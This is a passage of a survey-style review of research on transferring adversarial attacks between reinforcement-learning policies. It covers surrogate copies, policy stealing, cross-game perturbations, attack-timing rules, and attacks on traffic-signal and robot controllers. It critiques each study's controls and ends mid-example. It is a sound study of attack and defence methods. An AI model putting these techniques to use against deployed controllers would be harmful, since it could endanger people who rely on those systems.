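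In a separate test, Behzadan and Hsu trained a second agent to decide when to interfere, using the copy's Q-values to pick the worst action. They assumed that every perturbation would produce the intended action. With copies made from 5,000 steps, 7 to 9 interventions reduced each target's return by about 490 points, nearly all of it if a perfect episode scores 500. With copies made from 1,000 steps, the reduction was still between 478 and 487 points.

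The attacker could therefore use even a poor copy to plan when and how the target should go wrong, but forcing those errors is harder. Against the DQN target, the plan based on 1,000 recorded steps needed about 10.6 forced errors, almost all within the first 14 steps. The FGSM attack using the same copy changed only 3.3 actions per episode on average, so it probably could not have carried out the plan.

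An imitator needs only states and actions, but Inkawhich and colleagues gave theirs millions of them. Behzadan and Hsu's copy needed only a few thousand steps, but it also needed the rewards and a replica environment. Atari observations are far larger than CartPole's, so DQfD may need more steps to copy an Atari agent. Neither paper reports how often the copy chose the same action as the original. Behzadan and Hsu say their copies hadn't trained long enough to play CartPole optimally, so an attacker doesn't need a copy that is good at the task.

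### Identifying the learning algorithm first

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, aimed for a closer copy. Their attacker can run the target in its normal environment and see its actions, as a customer who has bought a robot might. The attacker trains 50 agents with each of five algorithms, then trains a classifier to recognise which algorithm trained an agent from a sequence of up to 200 of its actions. On CartPole, the classifier identified the algorithm 82.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

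The attacker then trains a copy with that algorithm, rewarding it when a second network can't distinguish its play from the target's. For a PPO target on CartPole, the copy's action probabilities were nearly identical to the target's in 97% of states. An agent trained from scratch with the same algorithm behaved quite differently from the target. When the attacker used PPO to copy an agent trained with another algorithm, the copy never reached the target's reward.

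Chen and colleagues then made 1,000 FGSM perturbations per surrogate on Pong and found that they transferred better when the surrogate shared the target's algorithm. They present this as a benefit of copying, but they compared the copies only with ordinary agents trained with other algorithms. They did not test an agent trained from scratch with the target's algorithm, which might have done just as well. They also used an ε of 0.15 and no random control. If their pixel values run from 0 to 1, this ε is three times the upper limit of the noise that ruined the Pong agent's play in Kos and Song's experiment.

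Experiments by Inkawhich and colleagues give another reason to doubt that the surrogate's algorithm has to match the target's. Their imitators were plain classifiers with a different architecture from the targets, but attacks made with them did about as much damage as attacks made with a surrogate that shared the target's algorithm. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes a later extraction method by Zhuang and colleagues, Stealthy Imitation, that recovers a policy through black-box queries.

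### Does a better copy make a better attack?

A copy can choose the same actions as the target and still have a different gradient. For example, two linear policies might each take two inputs that are always equal in the recordings. If the target puts all its weight on the first input and the copy puts all its weight on the second, they agree on every recorded observation. But an attack made on the copy changes only the second input, which has no effect on the target.

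A less accurate copy can have a better gradient. Suppose the target's weights are (3, 1) and the copy's are (1, 3). If the inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance, the policies choose the same action only about 70% of the time. But all the weights are positive, so whenever the policies agree, FGSM on the copy gives the same perturbation as a white-box attack on the target. When they disagree, the attack pushes the input away from the copy's action and toward the one the target already chose. Accuracy therefore matters, but an attacker can't judge from it how well the perturbations will transfer.

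In *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026) compared copies of a target PPO policy. The target controls the traffic lights at a simulated junction in Cologne, using reports of the queues and waiting times on each road. The attacker can add imaginary vehicles to the two lanes of one road but can't remove vehicles or alter the reports from other roads. A copy given reports from every road predicted the target's choices with 99% accuracy, compared with 79% for a copy given only the reports from the attacker's road.

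| Attack | Average wait with up to 10 fake vehicles per lane | With up to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 s | 5.3 s |
| Through the 99% imitator | 16.7 s | 26.7 s |
| Through the 79% imitator | 15.4 s | 27.2 s |
| Always report the maximum | 17.5 s | 28.4 s |
| Random number of fake vehicles | 9.8 s | 16.2 s |

Attacks using the better copy of the target were not consistently more effective than those using the weaker one. An attacker with no copy did at least as well by always reporting the longest possible queue. In a separate comparison at ten vehicles, using the target's own gradients raised the average wait only slightly, from 16.4 seconds with the weaker copy to 17.0.

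Saleh and colleagues explain that the attacker can only raise two numbers and knows in advance that raising them will draw green time to that road. FGSM needs a surrogate to find the sign of each change, but here the attacker already knows the signs. An attacker who alters a camera image has thousands of signs to get right, so the result may not extend to policies that use images. The random attack may also have done less harm simply because it added fewer vehicles. With a limit of 20, it caused about the same delay as an attack that always reported the maximum with a limit of 10.

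### A robot attacked from 20 recorded drives

Policies for robots and vehicles often have far more inputs than the traffic-light attacker could alter. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attacked policies trained to earn reward while respecting a safety limit, such as a maximum speed. The attacker has 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and never queries the target, but does need an environment that matches the target's task, and its rewards.

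From these, the attacker trains three networks:

- a danger score, which is low for observations like those in the recordings and high for observations that the attacker's own learner reaches;
- a surrogate policy, which learns the task while trying to keep the danger score low;
- a dynamics model, which predicts the next observation from the current observation and an action.

At each step, the attacker searches for the perturbation that would make the surrogate take the most dangerous action, judging danger by the predicted next observation. The surrogate isn't trained to reproduce the recorded actions, so it isn't a close copy of the target.

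In a simulated car task with 300-step episodes, the largest perturbations raised the average number of safety violations from 0.10 to 256.62. The attack did more damage than the random controls in 12 of 15 cases, which covered five tasks at three budgets each. The other three cases were at the lower budgets on two of the tasks.

Fan and colleagues also replaced the target's recordings with those of another policy trained independently for the same task. Across 11 pairs of policies, attacks that used the other policy's recordings did a median of 1.03 times as much damage as attacks that used the target's own. On one task, the attack worked only with the other policy's recordings. So the attacker doesn't have to watch the target, provided they can watch another policy doing the same job safely. However, the surrogates in these tests shared the targets' learning algorithm, a version of PPO with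 a safety limit, which may have helped.

The team then attacked a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs under the transferred attack, but in none of the 5 runs under random perturbations of the same size and none of the 20 undisturbed runs. Two other attacks used the same surrogate but looked for the perturbation that would most change the surrogate's action, whether or not the new action was dangerous. The robot left the track in only 10 of 25 runs under these attacks.

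When the attacker had the target's own gradients, one of those two methods worked as well as the attack aimed at danger, and the robot left the track in all five runs under each. When the attacker had no access to the target, the damage score, which counts unsafe steps and steps lost after the robot leaves the track, fell from 83.9% to 34.7% for the method that only tried to change the action. For the attack aimed at danger, it fell from 81.9% to 65.2%. Transfer therefore depends on what the attacker uses the surrogate to look for, as well as on how closely the surrogate resembles the target. In all these runs, the attacker altered the 130 numbers that the robot's software passes to the policy, not the scene in front of the camera, so a real attacker would first have to break into that software.

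## Attacks carried from one game or task to another

Huang and colleagues claimed only that attacks transfer between policies trained for the same task. Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, tested whether they also transfer between tasks. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a formal description of an environment, and each MDP here is one Atari game. Korkmaz computed a perturbation from a single frame of one game and added it, unchanged, to every frame that a different policy received in a different game. In some cases the second policy's score fell almost to the lowest possible value.

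### High-sensitivity directions

A perturbation has a length and a direction, meaning which inputs go up or down and in what proportion. Korkmaz calls v a high-sensitivity direction for a policy if, for some small ε,

- adding εv to every observation greatly reduces the policy's expected return, and
- adding a random vector of the same length leaves the expected return about the same.

The random control is therefore part of the definition. Korkmaz defines harm by return, since a changed action may do no damage.

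A linear policy shows why such directions exist. Suppose it computes a score wₐ·s for each action a in state s and takes the action with the highest score. Adding εv to the state changes the score of action a by the same amount, ε(wₐ·v), in every state. If v is the weight vector of one action b, and the other actions' weight vectors are not too similar to it, b's score rises the most. With a large enough ε, the policy chooses b in every state, and if b is often a bad move, the return falls sharply. A random vector of the same length has far less effect because its contributions to each score mostly cancel out, as in the earlier linear example.

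So it isn't surprising that one perturbation can work throughout a game. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul, 2021) reports this for universal perturbations, which cut the performance of agents in three Atari games by up to 100% while changing no input value by more than 0.01. But the linear argument concerns a single set of weights, so it doesn't explain why the same direction would work on a policy trained for another game.

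### From one frame to another game

Korkmaz trained agents on six games with double DQN (DDQN). To find a direction, the attack takes a random frame from a random episode and searches for a small change that makes the policy choose a worse action. One search method, by Carlini and Wagner (C&W), penalises the squared size of the change. The other, ENR, also penalises the sum of the absolute changes, so it tends to alter fewer pixels. The attack then rescales the change to a fixed ℓ2 norm, κ, chosen so that Gaussian noise of that norm does little harm.

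The settings differ in where the direction comes from. In the individual state setting, the attacker computes a new direction for every frame. In the episode-independent setting, the attacker computes one direction from a single frame and uses it throughout another episode of the same game. In the environment-independent setting, that frame comes from a different game.

Korkmaz measures the impact of an attack over ten episodes as

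(undisturbed score − score under attack) / (undisturbed score − worst score),

where the worst score comes from taking the worst action in every state. If an agent scores 21 in Pong when undisturbed, −21 at worst and 0 under attack, the impact is 0.5.

| Attacked game | Gaussian noise | ENR, new direction each frame | ENR, one direction, same game | ENR, one direction, other game | C&W, one direction, same game | C&W, one direction, other game |
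|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| RoadRunner | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| JamesBond | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| TimePilot | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Pong | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Transfer between games depends heavily on how the attacker searches for the direction. ENR directions from another game did far more damage than noise in all six games, but C&W directions from another game did no more damage than noise in three of them. In CrazyClimber, a C&W direction had an impact of 0.96 when it came from the game itself and 0.04 when it came from another game.

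The results also don't list the source game for each cross-game value, so some values may come from unusually favourable pairs of games. When Korkmaz tried ENR directions from each of the six games on the others, RoadRunner stood out because directions transferred both to and from it. In half of the games, a direction from another game did about as much damage as the game's own, or more.

In the JamesBond row, oddly, a new perturbation for every frame did much less harm than a fixed one. The fixed perturbation kept pushing the policy towards one action, which stopped the player from jumping far enough to clear obstacles. The new perturbations led to a different action in each frame, which hindered the player much less.

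Gaussian noise is an imperfect control for ENR because it spreads the change across all 28,224 input values. Noise with an ℓ2 norm of 1 changes a typical value by about 0.006, while a perturbation of the same norm confined to 25 values changes each by 0.2. A few conspicuous spots might be enough to disturb the policy, so, as with the ℓ1 attacks on Pong, a fairer control would move the same pixel changes to random positions. The C&W results for RoadRunner and Pong are harder to explain by conspicuous spots, since the C&W search isn't designed to alter few pixels.

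### Policies trained to resist attack

Korkmaz then attacked agents trained with SA-DDQN, the double-DQN version of the SA-DQN defence, using directions computed on ordinary DDQN agents.

| Attacked game | Gaussian noise | Direction from an ordinary policy, same game | Direction from an ordinary policy, other game |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Pong | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
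| BankHeist | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.24 |

The other game was CrazyClimber for both RoadRunner and Pong, so an attacker could have done serious damage to these two defended agents without access to their weights or the games they played.

Korkmaz concludes that the defended agents learn non-robust features similar to those of ordinary agents. A simpler explanation for at least part of the damage is that the defended agents may have faced disturbances their training didn't cover. SA-DDQN trains agents to tolerate a small change to each pixel, but a limit on the ℓ2 norm lets the attacker change a few pixels by much more.

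### The shared-features explanation

The idea of non-robust features comes from image classification. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature f as any number computed from an image x. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation δ within the attacker's budget:

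E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A useful, non-robust feature helps predict the class, but a small change to the input can reverse its prediction. Suppose that 10,000 pixels are on average 0.01 brighter than mid-grey for one class and 0.01 darker for the other, and that each pixel varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.3. A single pixel is almost useless for identifying the class. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.003, so it identifies the class more than 99.9% of the time. An attacker can reverse the answer by shifting every pixel by 0.02 in the right direction, a change a person would hardly see.

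Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real image sets contain such features. They perturbed each training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, until an ordinary classifier assigned it to a chosen wrong class. They then relabelled each image with its wrong class and trained a new classifier on them. Every label in this training set looks incorrect to a person, but when the wrong classes were random, the new classifier still correctly identified 63.3% of normal test images, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

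In a second version, every image of a given class received the same wrong label, so a classifier that relied on the visible content of the training images would give wrong answers at test time. The classifier still got 43.7% right, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that help to classify normal images.

If these patterns are in the data, networks trained separately on similar data are likely to learn them, so a perturbation that alters them should fool all of those networks. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on perturbed images made with a ResNet-50. The better a design learned from those images, the more often attacks on the ResNet-50 also fooled an ordinary classifier of that design. They accept that adversarial examples can have other causes, and cite Nakkiran, who built perturbations that don't transfer and from which a new classifier learns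 nothing useful.

Korkmaz extends the idea from image sets to games, arguing that different Atari games contain correlated non-robust features, which policies learn in each game. Apart from the transfer itself, the main evidence is that the perturbations push policies towards particular actions. In CrazyClimber, 71% of the changed actions became the same action. In RoadRunner, 28% became one of two actions that move the player left, compared with about 11% if the changes had spread evenly over 18 actions. Korkmaz takes this as a sign that the perturbation direction matches something the policy uses to choose its action.

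That is weak evidence for a learned feature, because in the linear policy described earlier, any fixed perturbation favours the same action in every state, whether or not the perturbation resembles anything useful in the game.

### A shared emulator and network design

The agents could also share a weakness for reasons other than similarities between the games. They all learnt from frames produced by one emulator, the Arcade Learning Environment, through the same software, and all used DDQN or a close relative.

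In a common network design for Atari agents, each first-layer filter covers 8 by 8 pixels and moves across the frame 4 pixels at a time. A pattern that repeats every 4 pixels therefore adds the same amount to a filter's output at every position. These additions could build up into a large disturbance in any network of this design, whatever game it had learnt to play. Random noise lacks this regularity and mostly cancels out within each filter, so a control test using random noise wouldn't reveal this effect.

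Korkmaz tested the effect of architecture only in Pong. Directions computed on one DDQN variant had an impact of 1.0 on all four variants tested if computed in Pong, and between 0.966 and 0.995 if computed in another game. The four variants are similar. Two use prioritised replay, which changes how often the agent learns from each stored experience but doesn't change the network. The duelling variants split the later layers into two branches. Pong is also the easiest of the six games to attack, so near-total damage there is weak evidence of whether a different network would have resisted the attack in BankHeist or TimePilot.

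Work on image classifiers gives another reason to suspect that shared training methods help attacks transfer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) extracted non-robust features from a classifier trained on labelled images, then trained new networks on those features alone. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, a network trained with labels kept 64.5% of the accuracy that normal images gave. A diffusion model, which learns by removing noise from images, kept only 14.1%. With robust features, the figures were 88.0% and 86.1%. They also found that adversarial examples hardly transferred between models trained so differently.

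Non-robust features may therefore depend on both the data and the learning method. All the agents in the cross-game tests learn to estimate Q-values, so they may share weaknesses that another kind of policy lacks. The earlier transfer between DQN, TRPO and A3C agents suggests that shared weaknesses aren't limited to one algorithm, at least when the agents play the same game.

The two explanations overlap, because a quirk of the emulator is also a feature of the training environment. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes non-robust features that are entangled with meaningful patterns from those that are artefacts of a dataset. If Atari agents share weaknesses of the first kind, an attack might also work on policies that use camera images. If the attack depends on how the emulator draws frames or how the software shrinks them, it should stop working once those change.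 It would help to test whether directions transfer between agents that play the same games but have differently processed frames and quite different networks. Until then, the results are good evidence that attacks transfer between similar Atari agents, but much weaker evidence of why they do.

### A rule for when to attack

Li, Pan and Cambria (2022), in *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning*, transferred only the rule for when to attack from one game to another. They trained a DQN that takes the target's frames as input and outputs, at each step, whether to attack. For every attack, the system computed a white-box perturbation from the target's own weights using projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small FGSM steps and keeps the total within the budget.

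The timing rule's reward gives equal weight to two quantities. The first is the share of attacks that change the target's action, minus the share of steps attacked. The second is the damage to the target's return, scaled between an upper and a lower bound. Li, Pan and Cambria also use this reward as the attack's final score. The table compares each rule with a baseline that spreads attacks uniformly over the episode.

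| Attacked game | Rule from Pong | Rule from Seaquest | Rule from Boxing | Rule from Ms. Pac-Man | Rule from Fishing Derby | Uniform timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| Seaquest | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Boxing | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Fishing Derby | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

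Li, Pan and Cambria report losses of up to 90%, but the Seaquest rule scored 96% lower in Pong than the rule trained there. In all 20 transfers, the imported rule scored lower than the uniform-timing baseline, which casts doubt on their view that scores of around 0.5 show some remaining transfer. A rule that attacked at every step and always succeeded would also score 0.5 if it drove the return to its lower bound, because it would get full credit for damage and no credit for attacking sparingly.

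Some rules may have stopped attacking altogether. The Seaquest and Fishing Derby rules have identical scores in all three games that neither had trained on. Both scored near zero in Pong, as would a rule that left a strong player alone. Their 0.48 in Ms. Pac-Man is also consistent with not attacking, if the undisturbed agent already falls far short of the upper bound.

The timing rules transferred much better between perturbation methods than between games. On Seaquest, the rule trained with PGD scored 0.81 with PGD, 0.81 with FGSM and 0.72 with C&W. What it had learnt about critical moments in Seaquest did not help it recognise them in Pong.

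### Attackers trained on many variations

An attacker can also prepare for an unfamiliar target by practising on many different ones. Pan, Cao and colleagues tried this on two simulated walking bodies, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, in the 2020 workshop paper *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning with Domain Randomization*. The policies receive numbers describing the body's state instead of images. Domain randomisation means training on many varied versions of an environment so that the result depends less on any one of them.

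The attacker is a neural network g that takes the observation s as input and outputs a perturbation ε·tanh(g(s)). Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, no input changes by more than ε. During training, the attacker perturbs the observations of surrogate policies, receives the negative of their reward, and learns to lower the surrogates' estimates of future reward. Pan and colleagues then tested it on a policy trained under conditions they had held out.

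| What varied | Versions | Result of training the attacker on varied surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Body dynamics | 21 sets of masses | As good as or better than transfer without variation |
| Network depth | 2, 3 or 4 layers | As good as or better |
| Action space | 4 to 8 dimensions | As good as or better |
| Learning algorithm | DDPG, NAF, SAC and PPO | Not always better; transfer was often strong without variation |
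| Reward | 5 functions | Weakest transfer; sometimes worse than without variation |

The results are charts of the return, averaged over 100 episodes, without exact values. In some tests, the transferred attacker did more damage than white-box FGSM or PGD. This is plausible because those two methods attack each step separately, while the trained attacker learns from the whole episode. In one HalfCheetah test with ε = 0.2, an attacker trained against a SAC policy did more damage to a DDPG policy than an attacker trained against DDPG did.

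Pan and colleagues did not compare their attackers with random perturbations of the same size. They tested perturbations of up to 0.6, which is about 34 degrees for the inputs that are joint angles in radians. Random noise that large might also make a walking robot fall, so the comparisons between attackers are more informative than the total damage.

Varying everything at once did not always help, perhaps because different reward functions can give the attacker conflicting training signals. In Walker2d, the reward functions correspond to different walking speeds, from 0 to 10. A perturbation that makes the body move faster greatly reduces the return of a policy rewarded for standing still, but may raise the return of one rewarded for speed.

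The timing rule has the same weakness, since it has to identify the moments when a mistake does serious harm, and those depend on the game. Korkmaz's fixed perturbation doesn't need this knowledge, because it disturbs the network at every step. Changing the network's output therefore seems to be the more general part of an attack, while choosing when to attack and which mistake to cause requires knowledge of the task. An attacker without that knowledge can still apply a general perturbation at every step, but this is easier to detect.

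Pan and colleagues suggest defending policies by protecting information about the reward function. But in Walker2d, their attack still had some success against policies with an unfamiliar reward. Anyone watching a robot walk can also measure its speed.

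## Robot controllers trained by different methods

Attacks may transfer better in one direction than the other, as Goodfellow and colleagues found with digit classifiers. Two studies of robot controllers tested many pairs of policies in both directions. *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (Xiong, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) used simulated walking robots with policies that take joint positions and speeds as input. *Universal Adversarial Perturbation Attacks On Modern Behavior Cloning Policies* (Kalra, Patil and colleagues, 2025) used simulated manipulation tasks with policies that take camera images as input.

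### Starting a robot from a bad posture

Xiong and colleagues attack a policy by moving the robot, as a bump in the ground might, and let the policy observe the new posture correctly. Most attacks on policies instead falsify what the policy observes.

They begin with a safe run, a sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, s_T in which the robot never falls. A state s′ is adversarial for a policy if

- it lies within ε of some state sₖ on the safe run, where ε limits the change to each component of the state, such as a joint angle, and
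- the robot becomes unsafe when the policy takes control from s′.

The definition of unsafe depends on the robot. The one-legged Hopper is safe while its height z stays above 0.8 and its pitch p stays below 1. Xiong and colleagues turn this rule into a score, min(z − 0.8, 1 − p), and record its lowest value in the run. A negative score means the robot has failed, so a Hopper that sinks to a height of 0.75 with a pitch of 0.3 fails with a score of −0.05.

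The attacker searches for starting states that lead to low scores using Bayesian optimisation, which uses only each run's starting state and score. For each state on the safe run, the attacker simulates ten random starts nearby, fits a statistical model to their scores, and uses the model to choose 30 more starts. A run of 1,000 steps therefore takes 40,000 simulations. The attacker needs a simulator that can put the robot into any posture, but doesn't need the surrogate's weights.

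To set ε for each robot, the team started at 0.001 and raised it until random changes of that size made all of the robot's policies fail at least once in 1,000 runs. This gave 0.001 for Hopper, 0.0075 for the four-legged Ant and 0.02 for HalfCheetah. Random changes of this size rarely make the robot fail. Hopper's PPO policy failed from 0.41% of random starts and from 5.27% of the starts that the search tried. The search was hardly better than chance against the TRPO policy, which failed from 1.71% of random starts and 1.97% of the starts that the search tried.

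### States that defeat one policy but not another

The transferable ratio from policy A to policy B is the share of adversarial states found on A from which B also fails. Xiong and colleagues measured it for every pair among three Hopper policies, five Ant policies and six HalfCheetah policies, each trained with a different algorithm. On Hopper, the ratios with A2C and PPO as targets were as follows.

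| States found on | A2C also fails | PPO also fails | Source policy's failures from random starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 100% | 13% | 1.29% |
| PPO | 98% | 100% | 0.41% |
| TRPO | 97% | 23% | 1.71% |

An attacker who practises on PPO can defeat A2C almost every time, but one who practises on A2C will usually fail against PPO.

This asymmetry can arise because the two ratios for a pair of policies are the same number of shared failures divided by different totals. For example, if PPO fails from 100 states, A2C fails from 750 and both fail from 98, the shared failures are 98% of PPO's total and 13% of A2C's. The result would therefore make sense if A2C failed from nearly every state where PPO fails and from many others. A2C also failed from about three times as many random starts as PPO did, which suggests that it is the weaker policy.

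A2C didn't recover from the states found on PPO, but another controller probably could have recovered from nearly all of them. Xiong and colleagues also built a defence, a detector that recognises dangerous states and hands control to a backup policy trained to restore safety. When they attacked Hopper's PPO policy, this defence prevented 97.8% of the failures.

A2C may have fallen because the states were unfamiliar to it, and this is harder to rule out. A state found on PPO lies very close to a posture from PPO's own way of hopping. A2C may hop differently and might fall from PPO's ordinary postures too, in which case the search for adversarial states contributed little. Starting A2C from PPO's unperturbed states would have settled this, but the transferable ratios include no such control.

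Results varied on the other two robots. On Ant, more than 78% of the states found on the policy trained with DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions, also defeated each of the other four policies. Transfer was generally lower on HalfCheetah, where states found on the SAC policy rarely defeated any other.

A policy's general steadiness is not enough to predict whether a particular attack will work on it. Attacks found on the SAC policy for HalfCheetah transferred badly, possibly because that policy was weak. It failed from 4.40% of random starts, more than any other HalfCheetah policy, so steadier policies may have been able to handle many of the states that defeated it. But Ant's A2C policy failed from only 0.17% of random starts, compared with 0.42% for DDPG, and most of the adversarial states found on DDPG still defeated A2C.

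### Five ways to copy an expert

Kalra and colleagues attacked five policies trained by behaviour cloning. Their main tests use three robot-arm tasks from Robomimic, a public benchmark. The arm raises a small cube from a table in Lift, moves a drinks can from one bin to another in Can, and fits a square nut over a rod in Square, the hardest of the three. The policies receive camera images, the position of the arm's hand and the state of its gripper. The attacker alters only the images.

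The five policies represent the expert's actions differently.

| Method | How it chooses an action | What the attack increases |
|---|---|---|
| Plain behaviour cloning | The network outputs one action directly | Squared distance from the expert's action |
| LSTM-GMM | A network with a memory of earlier observations outputs a mixture of bell curves over possible actions | The expert action's negative log-probability |
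| Implicit behaviour cloning | The network assigns an "energy" to many candidate actions, and the policy picks one with low energy | The expert action's energy relative to other candidates |
| Diffusion Policy | The network starts with random numbers and removes noise in steps until a sequence of actions remains | The error in the network's estimate of the noise |
| VQ-BeT | A transformer, the type of network used in most language models, chooses codes that stand for short sequences of actions, then adds a correction | The errors in the codes and the correction |

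The more elaborate methods exist partly because plain cloning handles disagreement between demonstrations badly. If an expert steers left (−1) around an obstacle half the time and right (+1) the other half, the output with the smallest squared error is 0, which sends the robot straight into the obstacle. The other four methods can represent both choices.

These differences make the comparison a demanding test of transfer, because the attacker's surrogate and the target may compute their actions quite differently even though they have learnt the same task.

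### One perturbation for a whole task

The attacker looks for a universal perturbation δ that solves

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of E[L(π(s + δ), a)].

Here s is a recorded observation, a is the expert's action, π is the surrogate policy and L is its training loss. The attack does the opposite of training by looking for a change to the images that makes the surrogate worse at copying the expert.

The calculation goes as follows:

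1. Start with δ = 0.
2. Add δ to the images in a batch of demonstrations, keep each pixel between 0 and 1, and compute the surrogate's loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the images and add it to a running total, G.
4. After going through all the recordings, change every value in δ by a small step in the direction given by the sign of G. Cut back any value that has moved beyond ±ε.
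5. Reset G and repeat for a fixed number of passes.

The attacker decides how to change each pixel by adding up its gradients over all the recorded images. If brightening a pixel would raise the loss at rates of 0.5 and 0.4 in two images and lower it at a rate of 0.2 in a third, the total is 0.7, so the attacker brightens it in all three. Gradients of 0.5 and −0.5 would cancel out. A universal perturbation is therefore less precise than one computed for each frame, but the attacker can prepare it before the robot starts and needs no gradients while the robot runs.

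The method requires demonstrations as well as a surrogate. Kalra and colleagues say their transfer attacks need no access to the target's training data. But the surrogates and targets learnt the same benchmark tasks, so an attacker without recordings of the real robot's workplace might do worse.

The budget was ε = 16/256, or about 0.06 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Kos and Song's Pong agent did badly under random noise weaker than this, so Kalra and colleagues' random-noise control is important.

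### Retrained copies on the easiest task

Kalra and colleagues revised the paper in 2026, and the revision separates white-box attacks from grey-box transfer between retrained copies of the same method.

On Lift, a perturbation usually loses most of its effect when applied to a separately trained policy of the same type. The difference is clearest for VQ-BeT, where a perturbation computed on the target itself reduced its success rate to 0.41, but one computed on a separately trained VQ-BeT policy left it at 1.00.

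This is surprising if transfer comes from features in the training data, as Ilyas and colleagues argue for image classifiers. Attacks should then transfer well between two policies that share an architecture, a learning method and a task. Kalra and colleagues note in an earlier version of the paper that end-to-end training, which adjusts the image-processing layers along with the rest of the policy, gives the policies distinct internal representations. Different random starting weights might therefore produce image processors with different weaknesses, even when the training method is the same.

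But the success rate doesn't show how different the controllers are. An arm can reach slightly off-centre and still lift the cube, so a perturbation could alter many of its movements without causing a failure. VQ-BeT also still succeeded in two out of five attempts under the white-box attack. The perturbation may therefore have been too weak to remain effective after losing some of its effect in transfer, like the weaker distortions that Szegedy and colleagues tried on digit classifiers.

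The headline result for Lift, an 88% fall in LSTM-GMM's success, looks much more alarming. However, random noise of the same size as the attack reduced the policy's success rate on Lift to 0.41. In the paper's earlier version, LSTM-GMM succeeded every time without an attack. If it did so in the revision too, noise accounts for 59 of the 88 points and the attacker's optimisation adds 29, which is still substantial but about a third of the headline figure.

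### Diffusion Policy as surrogate and target

Transfer was most asymmetric on Square. Perturbations made on Diffusion Policy reduced the success rate of plain cloning to 0.04 and of VQ-BeT to 0.22, while Diffusion Policy's success rate stayed between 0.87 and 0.93 under perturbations made on the other methods.

The earlier version of the paper shows much the same asymmetry. The table gives that version's success rates on Square and does not include implicit cloning as a target. When the surrogate and target are the same, the attack is white-box.

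| Perturbation made on | Plain cloning | LSTM-GMM | Diffusion Policy | VQ-BeT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random noise) | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| Plain cloning | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| LSTM-GMM | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Implicit cloning | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| Diffusion Policy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| VQ-BeT | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 |

The random control is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of ε. No value in the optimised perturbation can exceed ε, so the typical size of the noise is at least as large as that of the perturbation.

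All the values are multiples of 0.02, as they would be if each came from 50 attempts. With so few attempts, a gap of less than about 20 points between two middling success rates could easily be chance. The gap between success rates under noise and under the perturbation made on Diffusion Policy is much more than 20 points for plain cloning and LSTM-GMM, and clearly more for VQ-BeT. The perturbation made on LSTM-GMM lowered VQ-BeT's success rate no more than noise did.

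Kalra and colleagues report that implicit cloning and Diffusion Policy appear more robust than the other methods, though for Diffusion Policy this is true only of some attacks. In the earlier version, a white-box perturbation, which uses the policy's own weights, reduced its success rate to zero on all three arm tasks. But attacks built using another policy did little damage to it on Square.

Transferred attacks can hurt Diffusion Policy on the Can task. In the same earlier version, it succeeded on every attempt under random noise, but on only 42% under perturbations made on plain cloning or VQ-BeT, and 72% under the perturbation made on LSTM-GMM. Testing only on Square would have given an operator a badly mistaken idea of how well Diffusion Policy resists transferred attacks.

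Part of the asymmetry on Square resembles the Hopper result. Diffusion Policy tolerates random noise better than the others, so a perturbation has to be unusually effective to defeat it, and one that does may well defeat weaker policies too. But noise tolerance doesn't always have this effect. On Lift, according to the earlier version, VQ-BeT still succeeded 94% of the time under the perturbation made on Diffusion Policy.

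Asymmetry can also arise without one policy being weaker overall. Take two linear policies with weights

A = (1, 1, 1, 1) and B = (4, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1).

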